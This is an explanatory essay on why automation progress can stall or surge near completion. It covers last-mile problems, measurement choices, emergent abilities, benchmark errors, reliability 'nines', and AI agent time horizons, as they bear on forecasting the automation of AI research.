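# Why automation stalls or speeds up near completion, and what that means for automating AI research

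## What it means for the last part of a task to be hard

Self-driving cars performed well in demonstrations years before any company could carry passengers without a human at the wheel. Predictions of a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence improved slowly for decades and then sharply in 2020, when the program AlphaFold 2 came close to the accuracy of laboratory experiments.

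Automation means getting machines to do work that people did before, and it seldom moves at an even pace. Two curves help describe this. A progress curve plots how much of a task machines can do, or how well they do it, against time. A difficulty curve plots the effort each further step of automation needs against the share of the task that machines already do. Effort can be measured in money, years of work or computing power, as long as the unit stays the same throughout.

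Suppose a team spends effort at a steady rate *r*, and that once machines do a share *x* of the task, automating more of it takes *d(x)* effort per unit of share. The automated share then grows at a rate of *r/d(x)*, so where the steps take ten times as much effort, the progress curve is a tenth as steep. Inferring difficulty from a flat stretch of the curve is less safe, because the flat stretch may only mean that the funders left and *r* fell.

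An automation effort has a last-mile problem when its final part takes far more time or money than its share of the task suggests. Difficulty is non-monotonic when it sometimes falls as the work progresses, so that a later step can take less time or money than an earlier one. Driving appears at first to have a last-mile problem, while protein structure prediction appears to have been hard in the middle and easy at the end.

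### Where the ideas come from

The phrase "last mile" comes from telecommunications. According to TechTarget's *7 last-mile delivery problems in AI and how to solve them*, the industry observed that the final stretch of line to each home cost far more to build and run than the line to the edge of the neighbourhood. This is because thousands of households share the cost of a trunk cable, while each house needs its own wire from the street. The National Research Council's *Broadband* (2002) found that these local links in the United States had mostly lagged far behind the rest of the network in speed.

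The last mile was expensive because it consisted of a great many small separate jobs, though people already knew how to run a wire to a house. When the phrase is used about AI, the remaining part may also include things that nobody yet knows how to do.

In business, "the last mile" usually refers to deployment. TechTarget quotes Ian Xiao, a manager in Deloitte Canada's AI consulting practice, who estimated that most companies put only 10% to 40% of their machine-learning projects into use. This is one consultant's guess from the time of the COVID-19 pandemic, but it points to work that testing the model alone leaves out, such as connecting it to old software and persuading staff to act on its output. In a 2015 post for the Social Media Collective, *The paradox of automation's "last mile"*, Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri instead used the phrase for the moving boundary between what machines can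 and cannot solve. They had spent nearly two years studying crowdwork, in which software sends small tasks to people around the world and feeds their answers into an online service.

Programmers have their own version, known as the ninety-ninety rule: the first 90% of the code takes up 90% of the development time, and the remaining 10% takes up the other 90%. Bentley's *Bumper-Sticker Computer Science*, a magazine column of September 1985, credits it to Tom Cargill of Bell Labs and calls it the "Rule of Credibility". The joke is that the shares of time add up to 180%. Taken literally, they mean that a line of code in the last tenth takes nine times as long to develop as an earlier line, and that a project with 90% of its code finished has used only half its development time. The entry *Ninety-Ninety Rule* in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, adds a law credited to the British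 computer scientist Douglas Hartree, under which the time left until completion tends to become constant, so the project never finishes.

These are sayings, and Bentley advised readers to take all of them with a grain of salt. But Marc Donner of IBM, another contributor to the column, offered a reason for the pattern. He estimated that 80% of programming bugs are syntax errors, 80% of the rest are trivial logic errors, and 80% of what then remains are pointer errors, meaning mistakes about where data sits in memory. The hard bugs are the remaining 0.8%. A programmer who clears the bugs in this order will report 99.2% of them fixed before starting on the hard ones.

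The third ancestor is a claim about AI itself. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who worked on machine translation in the 1950s, coined the term "first-step fallacy" for the belief that an early success must be a first step toward the goal. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus built on the idea. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, reviewed the field and found the same pattern in one area after another: dramatic early success, then sudden unexpected difficulty. In 1956 a chess program had beaten a weak player on a reduced board. By Dreyfus's account, the only improvement nine years later was that programs could play on a full-sized board, though still badly. On translation, Dreyfus quoted Bar-Hillel's diagnosis that researchers had quickly solved many problems, but only the simplest ones, and that the "few" left over were very hard.

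Dreyfus then asked what kind of difficulty this was. Each advance might take more effort than the one before, as it does when accelerating an object toward the speed of light. Or the field might be like a man climbing a tree to reach the moon, who gets measurably closer with every branch but can never get there by climbing. More effort still produces progress in the first case, but the second requires another method, and forecasters can't tell from the old method's progress curve when someone will find one.

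Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, applied the fallacy to the present era of AI and opened with predictions about self-driving cars that had not come true. *The Guardian* told readers in a 2015 headline that they would be permanent back-seat drivers from 2020. *Business Insider* expected 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020, and Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million within about a year.

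The fallacy is real, but Dreyfus concluded too much from it. We can infer little about the remaining distance from an early success or, for the same reason, from an early stall. Dreyfus held that good chess players rely on a marginal awareness of the whole board, which a step-by-step search through possible moves does not supply. The optimists of 1957 had promised a computer champion within ten years, and it took until 1997 for a computer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion. But Deep Blue won largely by searching through moves, so Dreyfus was wrong about what the delay meant.

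### Why difficulty should rise, and when it falls

The difficulty curve should rise if people automate the easiest tasks in a job first. As long as the difficulty of automating each task is fixed, each one will be at least as hard to automate as the one before it. The rise comes from the order in which people automate the tasks, so it would occur whatever the tasks were.

The argument assumes that people know beforehand how hard each part will be, and often they do not. Al Schapira of Bell Labs gave Bentley a pair of contradictory rules. One is to do the hard part first, since work on the easy part is wasted if the hard part proves impossible. The other is to do the easy part first, since what looks easy often turns out to be the hard part. The argument also assumes that people start with the easiest parts, and Kay (1980) complained that in machine translation they had done the reverse. They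 had given the computer the step they understood least, translation itself, while people still corrected the texts with coloured pencils and typed the final copy by hand.

A more important assumption is that each task takes a fixed amount of effort to automate, whatever else people automate before it. This assumption fails when several tasks need the same missing component. Building that component may take a lot of effort without finishing any task, but afterwards every task that depended on it becomes easy to automate.

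In a hypothetical job of ten tasks, four take 1 unit of effort each to automate. The other six take 5 units each if a team automates them separately, but only 0.5 each if it first builds a common component, which takes 12 units. A team that builds the component finishes four tasks in its first 4 units of effort, none in the next 12, and the remaining six in 3 more, for a total of 19 units. Automating all ten tasks separately would take 34.

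| Effort spent so far | Tasks done, working separately | Tasks done, building the component |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 5 | 4 |
| 14 | 6 | 4 |
| 16 | 6 | 4 |
| 17 | 6 | 6 |
| 19 | 7 | 10 |
| 34 | 10 | 10 |

After 15 units, the team that works separately has automated 60% of the job and needs 19 more units to finish. The team with the component has automated only 40% and appears to be stuck, but it needs only 4 more. If we count the component as part of the first task that uses it, the difficulty curve is 1, 1, 1, 1, 12.5, and then 0.5 for each of the last five tasks, which together take less work than the first four.

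Building the component saves work overall once three tasks use it, because each use saves 4.5 units. With six tasks waiting, it is worth building if it takes fewer than 27 units. But a team in the middle of the flat stretch may not know whether it will take 12, 27 or 200. Sponsors often see only the progress curve, so they cannot tell a component that is nearly ready from one that will never be finished. Mitchell describes recurring "AI winters", in which progress stalled and funding and jobs then became scarce. Such cuts lengthen the flat stretch, which makes the doubters look right.

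The history of AI roughly fits this pattern. Dreyfus observed in 1965 that overcoming the obstacles in game playing, problem solving and translation depended on success in pattern recognition, which was itself stuck. Around 2010, deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on data, began to provide a general way of recognising patterns. Mitchell credits it with the following decade's major advances in speech recognition, machine translation, image recognition, game playing and protein folding, among other fields. The networks had existed since the 1970s but had lacked huge datasets, fast parallel chips and better training methods.

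The ten-task example fits only loosely, since each field also needed work of its own. Mitchell's main complaint about deep learning is that the systems make unpredictable errors when a situation differs from their training data. So a shared component can produce a jump and still leave a last-mile problem. Suppose one of the six harder tasks did not use the component and took 20 units of effort. The team would finish nine tasks after 18.5 units and the tenth only after 38.5.

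### What counts as full automation

Where a progress curve ends depends on how one defines completion. A film studio might use AI to write the scripts, generate the pictures and voices, and edit the result, but keep one employee who is good at wording the instructions. The studio would keep this person for as long as the improvement was worth more than the salary, which is tiny beside the budget. Under the strictest definition, film-making at this studio is not fully automated and may not be for decades, although machines do 99.99% of the work. Forecasting full automation under that definition means forecasting when the last person will leave, which could depend on a pay rise or a change in the law.

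The puzzle goes away once the forecaster states a standard. The strictest standard allows no human involvement, even supervision, and the studio fails it. A looser one allows people to step in only when something unusual happens. Driverless taxi services that keep remote staff on call can meet this looser standard, even though a service with one helper for every car is a very different business from one with a helper for every thousand cars.

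A further standard is economic and requires that the work be cheaper without humans. Surveys of AI researchers have used a demanding version, quoted in Karnofsky's *Weak point in "most important century"*, in which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Karnofsky suspects that some respondents had a weaker standard in mind, such as machines that can do every task but that people do not trust with some of them. The gap between the two standards may matter greatly even if it covers only a small share of tasks, as Karnofsky concedes for the automation of scientific research.

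Anyone applying a cost test also has to decide whose time to count. In *The Future of Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1962) estimated that a machine that saved a translator two hours on a page could waste ten hours for a hundred readers of its clumsy output. The crowdwork that Gray and Suri studied raises a similar problem, because an online service may look automatic to its customers while people supply some of the answers.

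A job can meet these standards in any order. A law that reserves a post for a human can keep people involved long after machines have become cheaper, and a taxi company can run driverless cars and still lose money compared with using human drivers. The choice of standard also changes how hard the last part is. Engineers can leave a flooded road or a police officer's hand signals to remote staff if the standard allows it. Otherwise the car must handle these cases itself, and they may be the hardest part of the task.

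## How the choice of measure can make the end look slow or sudden

The shape of a progress curve depends partly on what its vertical axis measures. A steady improvement can look like a stall on one measure and a late surge on another.

Suppose software does a clerical job step by step, and its error rate per step starts at 50% and halves every year. The table's fourth column gives the chance that it gets every step of a 20-step job right. The last column gives the longest job it would get right half the time.

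| Year | Error per step | Accuracy per step | Success on a 20-step job | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.0001% | 1 |
| 1 | 25% | 75% | 0.3% | 2.4 |
| 2 | 12.5% | 87.5% | 7% | 5.2 |
| 3 | 6.3% | 93.8% | 28% | 11 |
| 4 | 3.1% | 96.9% | 53% | 22 |
| 5 | 1.6% | 98.4% | 73% | 44 |

Progress appears to slow when measured by accuracy per step, which rises by 25 percentage points in the first year but only 1.6 in the fifth. The share of jobs completed successfully barely rises for two years, then climbs from 7% to 73% over the next three.

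The difficulty curve also depends on the measure. If the team spends the same amount every year, a point of accuracy costs 16 times as much in the fifth year as in the first, while a point of job success costs about one-eightieth as much in the fourth year as in the first. So the same work appears to have a last-mile problem when measured by accuracy, but to get easier when measured by job success.

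### When every step has to go right

The figures for the 20-step job come from multiplying the steps' chances of success. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of what happened before it, and the software never corrects a mistake, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *pⁿ*. With a 50% chance on each step, the chance of getting all 20 right is about one in a million.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged this formula to calculate the longest job a system can do at a required success rate *s*, which is about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. Each halving of the error rate roughly doubles that length but adds fewer points to accuracy than the one before. AI progress can therefore appear to slow on short tests while the length of job that AI can finish grows exponentially.

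The researchers also tested how well the formula describes language models. They gave each model a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even for the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, and it fell further when the researchers planted mistakes in the earlier turns. The planted mistakes did not have this effect on models that reasoned before answering.

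In another test, GPT-5 could carry out over 2,100 steps in a single turn, while Claude Sonnet 4 could carry out 432. By the formula, a model needs 99.84% accuracy per step to get through 432 steps half the time, and 99.97% to get through 2,100. A fivefold difference in length could therefore come from a difference of about 0.13 percentage points in accuracy per step, which is too small for most benchmarks to detect.

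Failures can also cluster in a way that makes the formula too pessimistic. In a guest post for VentureBeat, Nikhil Mungel calculates that a ten-step workflow with 99% reliability per step succeeds about 90% of the time, but warns that in practice shared outages can be the main cause of failure. If the only fault is a login failure that stops all ten steps at once 1% of the time, the workflow succeeds 99% of the time.

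### S-shaped curves and log-odds

Forecasters often expect progress to follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, fast in the middle and slow again near 100%. They usually use the logistic curve, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*))), where *p* is progress, *t* is time, *m* is the date *p* reaches 50%, and *k* sets the speed.

A logistic curve becomes a straight line if we plot log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), instead of percentages. Log-odds are −4.6 at 1%, −2.2 at 10%, 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. The scale spreads out values near 0% and 100%, where an improvement may barely change the percentage. In the clerical example, the log-odds of getting a step right go from 0 to 1.1, 1.9, 2.7, 3.4 and 4.1, which is close to a steady climb after a slightly faster start.

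A logistic curve is symmetrical, so the last tenth takes as long as the first. The curve never reaches 0% or 100%, so the comparison has to run from 1% to 10% and from 90% to 99%. Each of these stretches covers 2.4 units of log-odds, and the middle, from 10% to 90%, covers 4.4. A forecaster can't learn whether the end will be slower than the start by fitting the curve to early data, because the equation makes the two equally long.

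The 20-step job's success rate takes 11 months to rise from 1% to 10%. A forecaster who fitted a logistic curve to that rise would expect the rise from 90% to 99% to take another 11 months. It actually takes nearly three and a half years, even though the error rate per step keeps halving. Forecasts that use a logistic curve to extrapolate the automated share of AI research also assume that the rise from 90% to 99% will take as long as the rise from 1% to 10%.

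### The dispute over emergent abilities

Language models learn by predicting text. Their average prediction error, called the loss, falls smoothly as developers add data, computing power and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. But Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, reported that some skills appear suddenly. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On a test of simple arithmetic, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then jumped at 13 billion parameters.

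Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring created many of these jumps. An exact-match test gives no credit for a sum unless every digit is right, so it resembles the 20-step job on a smaller scale. With five-digit answers, a model that gets half the digits right scores about 3%, and one that gets 90% right scores 59%. Multiple-choice tests work differently but can have the same effect. On a question with two options, a model goes from no credit to full credit when the probability it gives the right answer rises from 49% to 51%.

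Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic by counting how many symbols were wrong turned the jump into a smooth rise. A larger set of test questions also showed that even the smallest models sometimes got the exact answer, which a small test could easily miss. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring can hide gradual gains. They had found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved even in models scoring near chance. But they thought the scoring method was an incomplete explanation, partly because it did not explain why the intermediate steps of a solution suddenly become better than chance.

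A smoother measure is not always better. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) notes that a model which answers 2724 to the sum 4237 + 5487 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. Anyone who needs the total would be right to give that answer no credit.

Later experiments suggest that some jumps are more than scoring effects. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested models of three sizes throughout their training. On eight of twelve datasets, the models improved smoothly from the start. On the other four, which contained exam questions and maths word problems, they stayed at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2. For the exam questions, the researchers also tracked the probability a model gave to the right answer, which can rise by any amount, and still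 found a flat stretch. The models improved gradually after it, so this measure showed a bend in the curve rather than a sudden jump.

Berti and colleagues describe a sharper case. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and found that models memorised almost nothing from the biographies when their share of the text was below a certain threshold. The change at that threshold was abrupt even when measured by loss.

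Luck in training may account for other jumps. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models on addition, varying the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, those that could add numbers longer than any in their training and those that could not. The share of successful models mostly rose gradually with size. But developers usually train only one model of each size, because training is expensive, so they could see a jump when a larger model happens to succeed where a smaller one failed. The two groups remained when the researchers switched to a continuous measure, so each model really had learned the skill or failed to.

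Sun and Wang (2025), whose work Berti and colleagues review, pooled results from thousands of models and found no sharp jump on any of 12 benchmarks. This might be because pooling smooths out jumps that come at different sizes in different models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers still dispute how sudden emergent abilities are. I think the evidence shows only that all-or-nothing scoring explains many, but not all, of the reported jumps.

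### Benchmarks that cannot reach 100%

Mistakes in a test can also make progress appear to stall. If the answer key is wrong for 5% of the questions, a perfect system scores 95%. A system that improves from 90% to 99.9% on the other questions has cut its errors on them a hundredfold, but its overall score rises only from 85.5% to 94.9%.

This happened with GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. The leading models had levelled off at about 95%. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave 300 of the problems to several models and read every one that at least one model got "wrong". They discarded 26 as badly written and corrected the answer to another. These 27 made up 9% of the sample, although elsewhere they put the share of errors at 5%. One discarded problem described ten cattle stalls and then referred to them as twenty.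 The share of flawed questions can exceed the models' error rate because a model may still guess the intended answer to a bad question.

In most of the 15 benchmarks that researchers examined, flawed questions accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures, but the rest were real. For example, when a sentence described someone stirring coffee with a pen until "it" is full of ink, most of the models, which were current in January 2025, took "it" to mean the pen rather than the coffee. Developers who dismiss the last 5% as noise would miss such errors.

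Flawed questions can also lower scores that are well below the ceiling. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions. Models' scores rose by about 8 to 11 percentage points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on the questions that needed revision.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) looked for stalls across 60 language-model benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models' scores are too close together to separate statistically and are near the highest score it allows. They call it stagnation when the top scores are close together but well below that maximum, in which case the scores may spread out again as models improve. They rated 29 of the 60 benchmarks as highly saturated.

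That count also depends on a choice of measure. The researchers estimated uncertainty using the square root of the number of questions, so that very large benchmarks wouldn't dominate. This treats a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100. At 90% accuracy, the standard error rises from 0.3 points to 3, so the top models are much more likely to look tied. When the researchers used the full number of questions instead, only 18% of the benchmarks kept the same saturation level on a five-level scale, though the ranking barely changed. The finding that some benchmarks are more saturated than others is therefore more reliable than the count of 29. The index also takes the best score so far as the ceiling, so it cannot distinguish models that have mastered a task from models held back by errors in the answer key.

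Both problems affected SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming on real software projects. Akhtar and colleagues note that many of the tasks models often failed had checks that rejected working solutions, which held scores down. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) warned of growing contamination, meaning that models had seen test material during training, which pushes scores up. OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, and later reported that the leading models' pass rate on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The company then audited that test for flawed tasks as well.

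### Checking a curve on another scale

Readers can check whether a stall or surge remains on a different scale by converting percentages to log-odds. They can also look for a version of the test that gives partial credit, and check whether anyone has removed the faulty questions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends trying different prompts and subsets of questions too, and looking for a mechanism inside the model that would explain a jump.

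In the clerical example, most of the slowdown in accuracy per step disappears in log-odds, and so does the surge in finished jobs. The log-odds of finishing a 20-step job rise from −13.9 to −5.8, −2.6, −1.0, 0.1 and 1.0, so the yearly gains shrink from start to finish. The flat stretch that Du and colleagues found on exam questions is more robust, since it appears on both kinds of measure.

A surge that depends on the measure can still matter a great deal if that measure matches what users need. A clerk who checks every entry benefits from each step the software gets right, and would have had most of the benefit by the second year. A manager who wants to hand over the whole job needs all 20 steps to be right, and would have had little use for the software until the fourth or fifth year.

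## Why rare failures get harder to remove

A manager who hands over a whole job has to worry about rare failures, because nobody checks each step. Engineers count reliability in nines. Each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, so 90% reliability is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three.

Andrej Karpathy, who led AI work on Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, calls the path to a dependable product a "march of nines". *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem* quotes an October 2025 interview in which he said that a demonstration working 90% of the time is only the first nine, and that "every single nine is the same amount of work". Tesla gained two or three nines during his five years there. He expects the same pattern wherever mistakes have serious consequences, including in commercial software that holds people's personal data.

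If every nine takes the same effort *c*, cutting the failure rate to *ε* takes *c* × log₁₀(1/*ε*). As in the clerical example, each equal amount of effort then adds fewer percentage points than the last, and each point takes ten times as much effort as it did one nine earlier. A team working at a steady rate would gain nines at regular intervals without ever reaching 100%.

The Technium's *The March of Nines* treats the equal-work rule as workplace folklore and reports a harsher version, in which each nine takes ten times the time and money of the last. The next nine would then always take more time and money than all the earlier ones together. The essay argues that this happens because teams can't reach the next nine by doing more of the same. Raising a service's uptime from 99.9% to 99.99% takes new layers of backup, new monitoring and new work habits. Karpathy's equal-work rule draws on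 one person's experience, and The Technium gives no figures for the tenfold version.

### How reliable people already are

In 2022 Alyssa Vance, who had worked on AI for McDonald's drive-throughs, argued that self-driving cars had lagged behind other uses of AI because they need to be so reliable. Benchmarks measure average performance, but a driver or a surgeon has to avoid disaster in the worst cases. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the best programs levelled off at about 99.9% accuracy, or one error in 1,000. The United States has about one traffic death per 100 million miles, so if a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, about one decision in 10 billion is fatal.

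Vance offered these as rough estimates. The MNIST figure counts every wrong digit, while the driving figure counts only fatal errors, and most bad driving decisions do no harm. The number of nines also depends on the unit. The Technium puts human drivers at one injury per million miles and one death per 100 million. That is six nines per mile for injuries and eight for deaths, or eight and ten per decision.

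Vance was still right that a benchmark of ordinary size is too small to detect rare failures. A driver a thousand times more dangerous than average would probably get through 10,000 decisions without killing anyone. The drive-through system avoided the problem because it was limited to lines that people had approved in advance. Its language model generated no text, so it could not insult a customer.

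### Learning from a long tail

Many jobs have a long tail of situations that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of all cases. Vincent Vanhoucke, an engineer at the robotaxi company Waymo, has said that something a driver meets once in a lifetime happens to Waymo's fleet every week or month.

A simple model shows how this affects how many examples a system needs to learn from. It assumes that the *r*-th most common situation has frequency *C* × *r*^(−*a*), where *a* is above 1 and *C* makes the frequencies add up to 1. A smaller *a* means a heavier tail. The model also assumes that a system handles a situation correctly once it has seen one example of it, and fails otherwise.

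The chance that *n* random examples include no instance of a situation with frequency *p* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*np*). The examples therefore probably include the situations for which *np* is above 1, which are those ranked up to about *R* = (*Cn*)^(1/*a*). The frequencies beyond that rank add up to about *C* × *R*^(1−*a*)/(*a* − 1), so the share of cases that involve situations missing from the examples falls in proportion to *n*^(−(*a*−1)/*a*). Gaining one more nine takes 10^(*a*/(*a*−1)) times as much data, which is 100 times as much when *a* is 2 and 1,000 times as much when *a* is 1.5.

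| Failure rate | Examples needed, *a* = 2 | Examples needed, *a* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48 | 830 |
| 1% | 4,800 | 830,000 |
| 0.1% | 480,000 | 830 million |
| 0.01% | 48 million | 830 billion |

The multiplier stays above 10 no matter how large *a* is. If cost is proportional to the amount of data, even the harsher rule in The Technium underestimates the cost for a team that gathers its examples at random.

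Teams can do better by looking for rare cases. If engineers could obtain an example of any situation with equal effort, covering the *R* most common situations would take only *R* examples. Each additional nine of reliability would then require 10^(1/(*a*−1)) times as many examples, which is 10 times as many when *a* is 2 and 100 times as many when it is 1.5. Realistic simulation can have the same effect, but engineers can only simulate situations they have thought of or can generate automatically.

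Generalisation also helps, because it lets a system handle situations it has never seen. But if the system gets a fixed 90% of them right, it gains only one extra nine of reliability, and the next nine still takes 100 or 1,000 times as much data. To do better, the system has to generalise better as its data grow. Drago Anguelov of Waymo said in a 2021 talk that making machine learning robust to cases with almost no examples was still an open research problem.

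If a team's data grow exponentially, nines can arrive at a steady pace even though each takes far more data than the last. When data grow tenfold every year, a hundredfold increase takes two years and a thousandfold increase takes three, no matter how many nines the team already has. The same holds for computing power if the failure rate falls as a power of it. Someone who counted years rather than examples would then find that Karpathy's rule held. If growth stopped and data came in at a constant rate, each nine would take about 100 times as long as the one before when *a* is 2.

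### Proving that failures are rare

A team also has to show that it has gained the extra nine of reliability. If a system fails with probability *p*, it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. So showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and each further nine takes ten times as many. If one trial fails, the team needs about 4.7/*p* trials in total.

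By this rule, a carmaker would need 300 million miles without a death to show that its cars kill fewer than one person per 100 million miles. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing that an aircraft meets this target by testing alone would take three billion hours without such an error, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, so aircraft makers must also use the design to argue that it is safe.

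In the long-tail model, proving that a system has reached a given failure rate takes less data than reaching it. When *a* is 2, a system needs 480,000 examples to reach a failure rate of 0.1% and 3,000 trials to prove it. But training examples can come from a simulator or another company's records, whereas the trials have to match real use. A new version of the software may also behave differently, in which case the trials have to start over.

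### Time horizons and half-lives

AI systems are less reliable on longer tasks. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the system completes with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, gives AI agents the same tasks, and fits a curve of success against task length. The paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and that agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

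In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that agents succeed less often on longer tasks because they have a constant chance of failing during each minute the task would take a human. This is the formula for the 20-step job, with minutes in place of steps. Success declines exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon *T* is the half-life, so the chance of completing a task of length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*T*). An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

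If *T* is the 50% horizon, the horizon at any other success rate *s* is *T* × ln(*s*)/ln(0.5). The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it. Each further nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about three and a half years after the 50% horizon does, and each further nine takes almost two years more. METR (2026) later used a larger set of tasks and estimated doubling times of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At those rates, each further nine would take about 14 and 10 months, respectively.

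Ord compared the model with METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original estimates for GPT-5. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from an analysis METR (2026) published in March.

| AI model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's model | *T* | 0.32*T* | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
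| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |

The measured ratios are all below Ord's, and the gap has widened. Some of the widening may come from how METR fits its curve. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks, which flattened the curve, raising its 50% horizon and lowering its 80% horizon. Replacing its results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect ones reduced the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and nearly doubled the 80% horizon to over 2 hours. The original 50% estimate was also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

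In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the constant-hazard model and accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. The curve adds a parameter *k*, making the chance of success 2^(−(*t*/*T*)^*k*). It matches Ord's original model when *k* is 1, but when *k* is below 1, the risk of failing in the next minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans.

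With *k* at 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 0.15 of the 50% horizon, which is closer to the recent measurements. The 99% horizon shrinks to about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of 37 seconds, compared with ten minutes under the original model. But the revised model gives a higher chance of success on long tasks, with 6% instead of 0.1% on a task ten times as long as the 50% horizon.

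Nobody knows which curve is right at a 99% success rate. Ord reports that METR's curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull, yet the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as METR's. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

It is also unclear why the risk of failure falls during a task. It may fall because agents recover from some mistakes, but Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easier and harder tasks would produce the same pattern even if the risk within each task were constant. METR's results for GPT-5 show that tasks do vary widely in difficulty. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

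The same proportional increase in human time also doesn't always make tasks harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks barely got harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The doubling time seems more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3.

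People do not reach 99% on long tasks either. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and a little over 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* therefore argues that requiring the same success rate at every task length probably understates how fast AI is approaching human level.

### Reliability apart from ability

Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and a corrected set of 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran every task five times, then reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random.

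Over those 24 months the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on customer service and very small ones on GAIA. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. The models' stated confidence matched their average success rate more closely over time, though on GAIA it did not become noticeably better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

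Part of this result comes from how the researchers scored consistency. Each task's score was (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that fails all five runs scores 1, the same as one that passes all five, while an agent that passes four scores 0.36. A model that improves from no passes to four out of five therefore scores as less consistent, though any user would prefer it. Reliability can thus look nearly flat while METR's 80% horizons grow about as fast as its 50% horizons. The study also has too few runs to measure the later nines, since a perfect record in 130 customer-service runs would only show a failure rate below about 2.3%.

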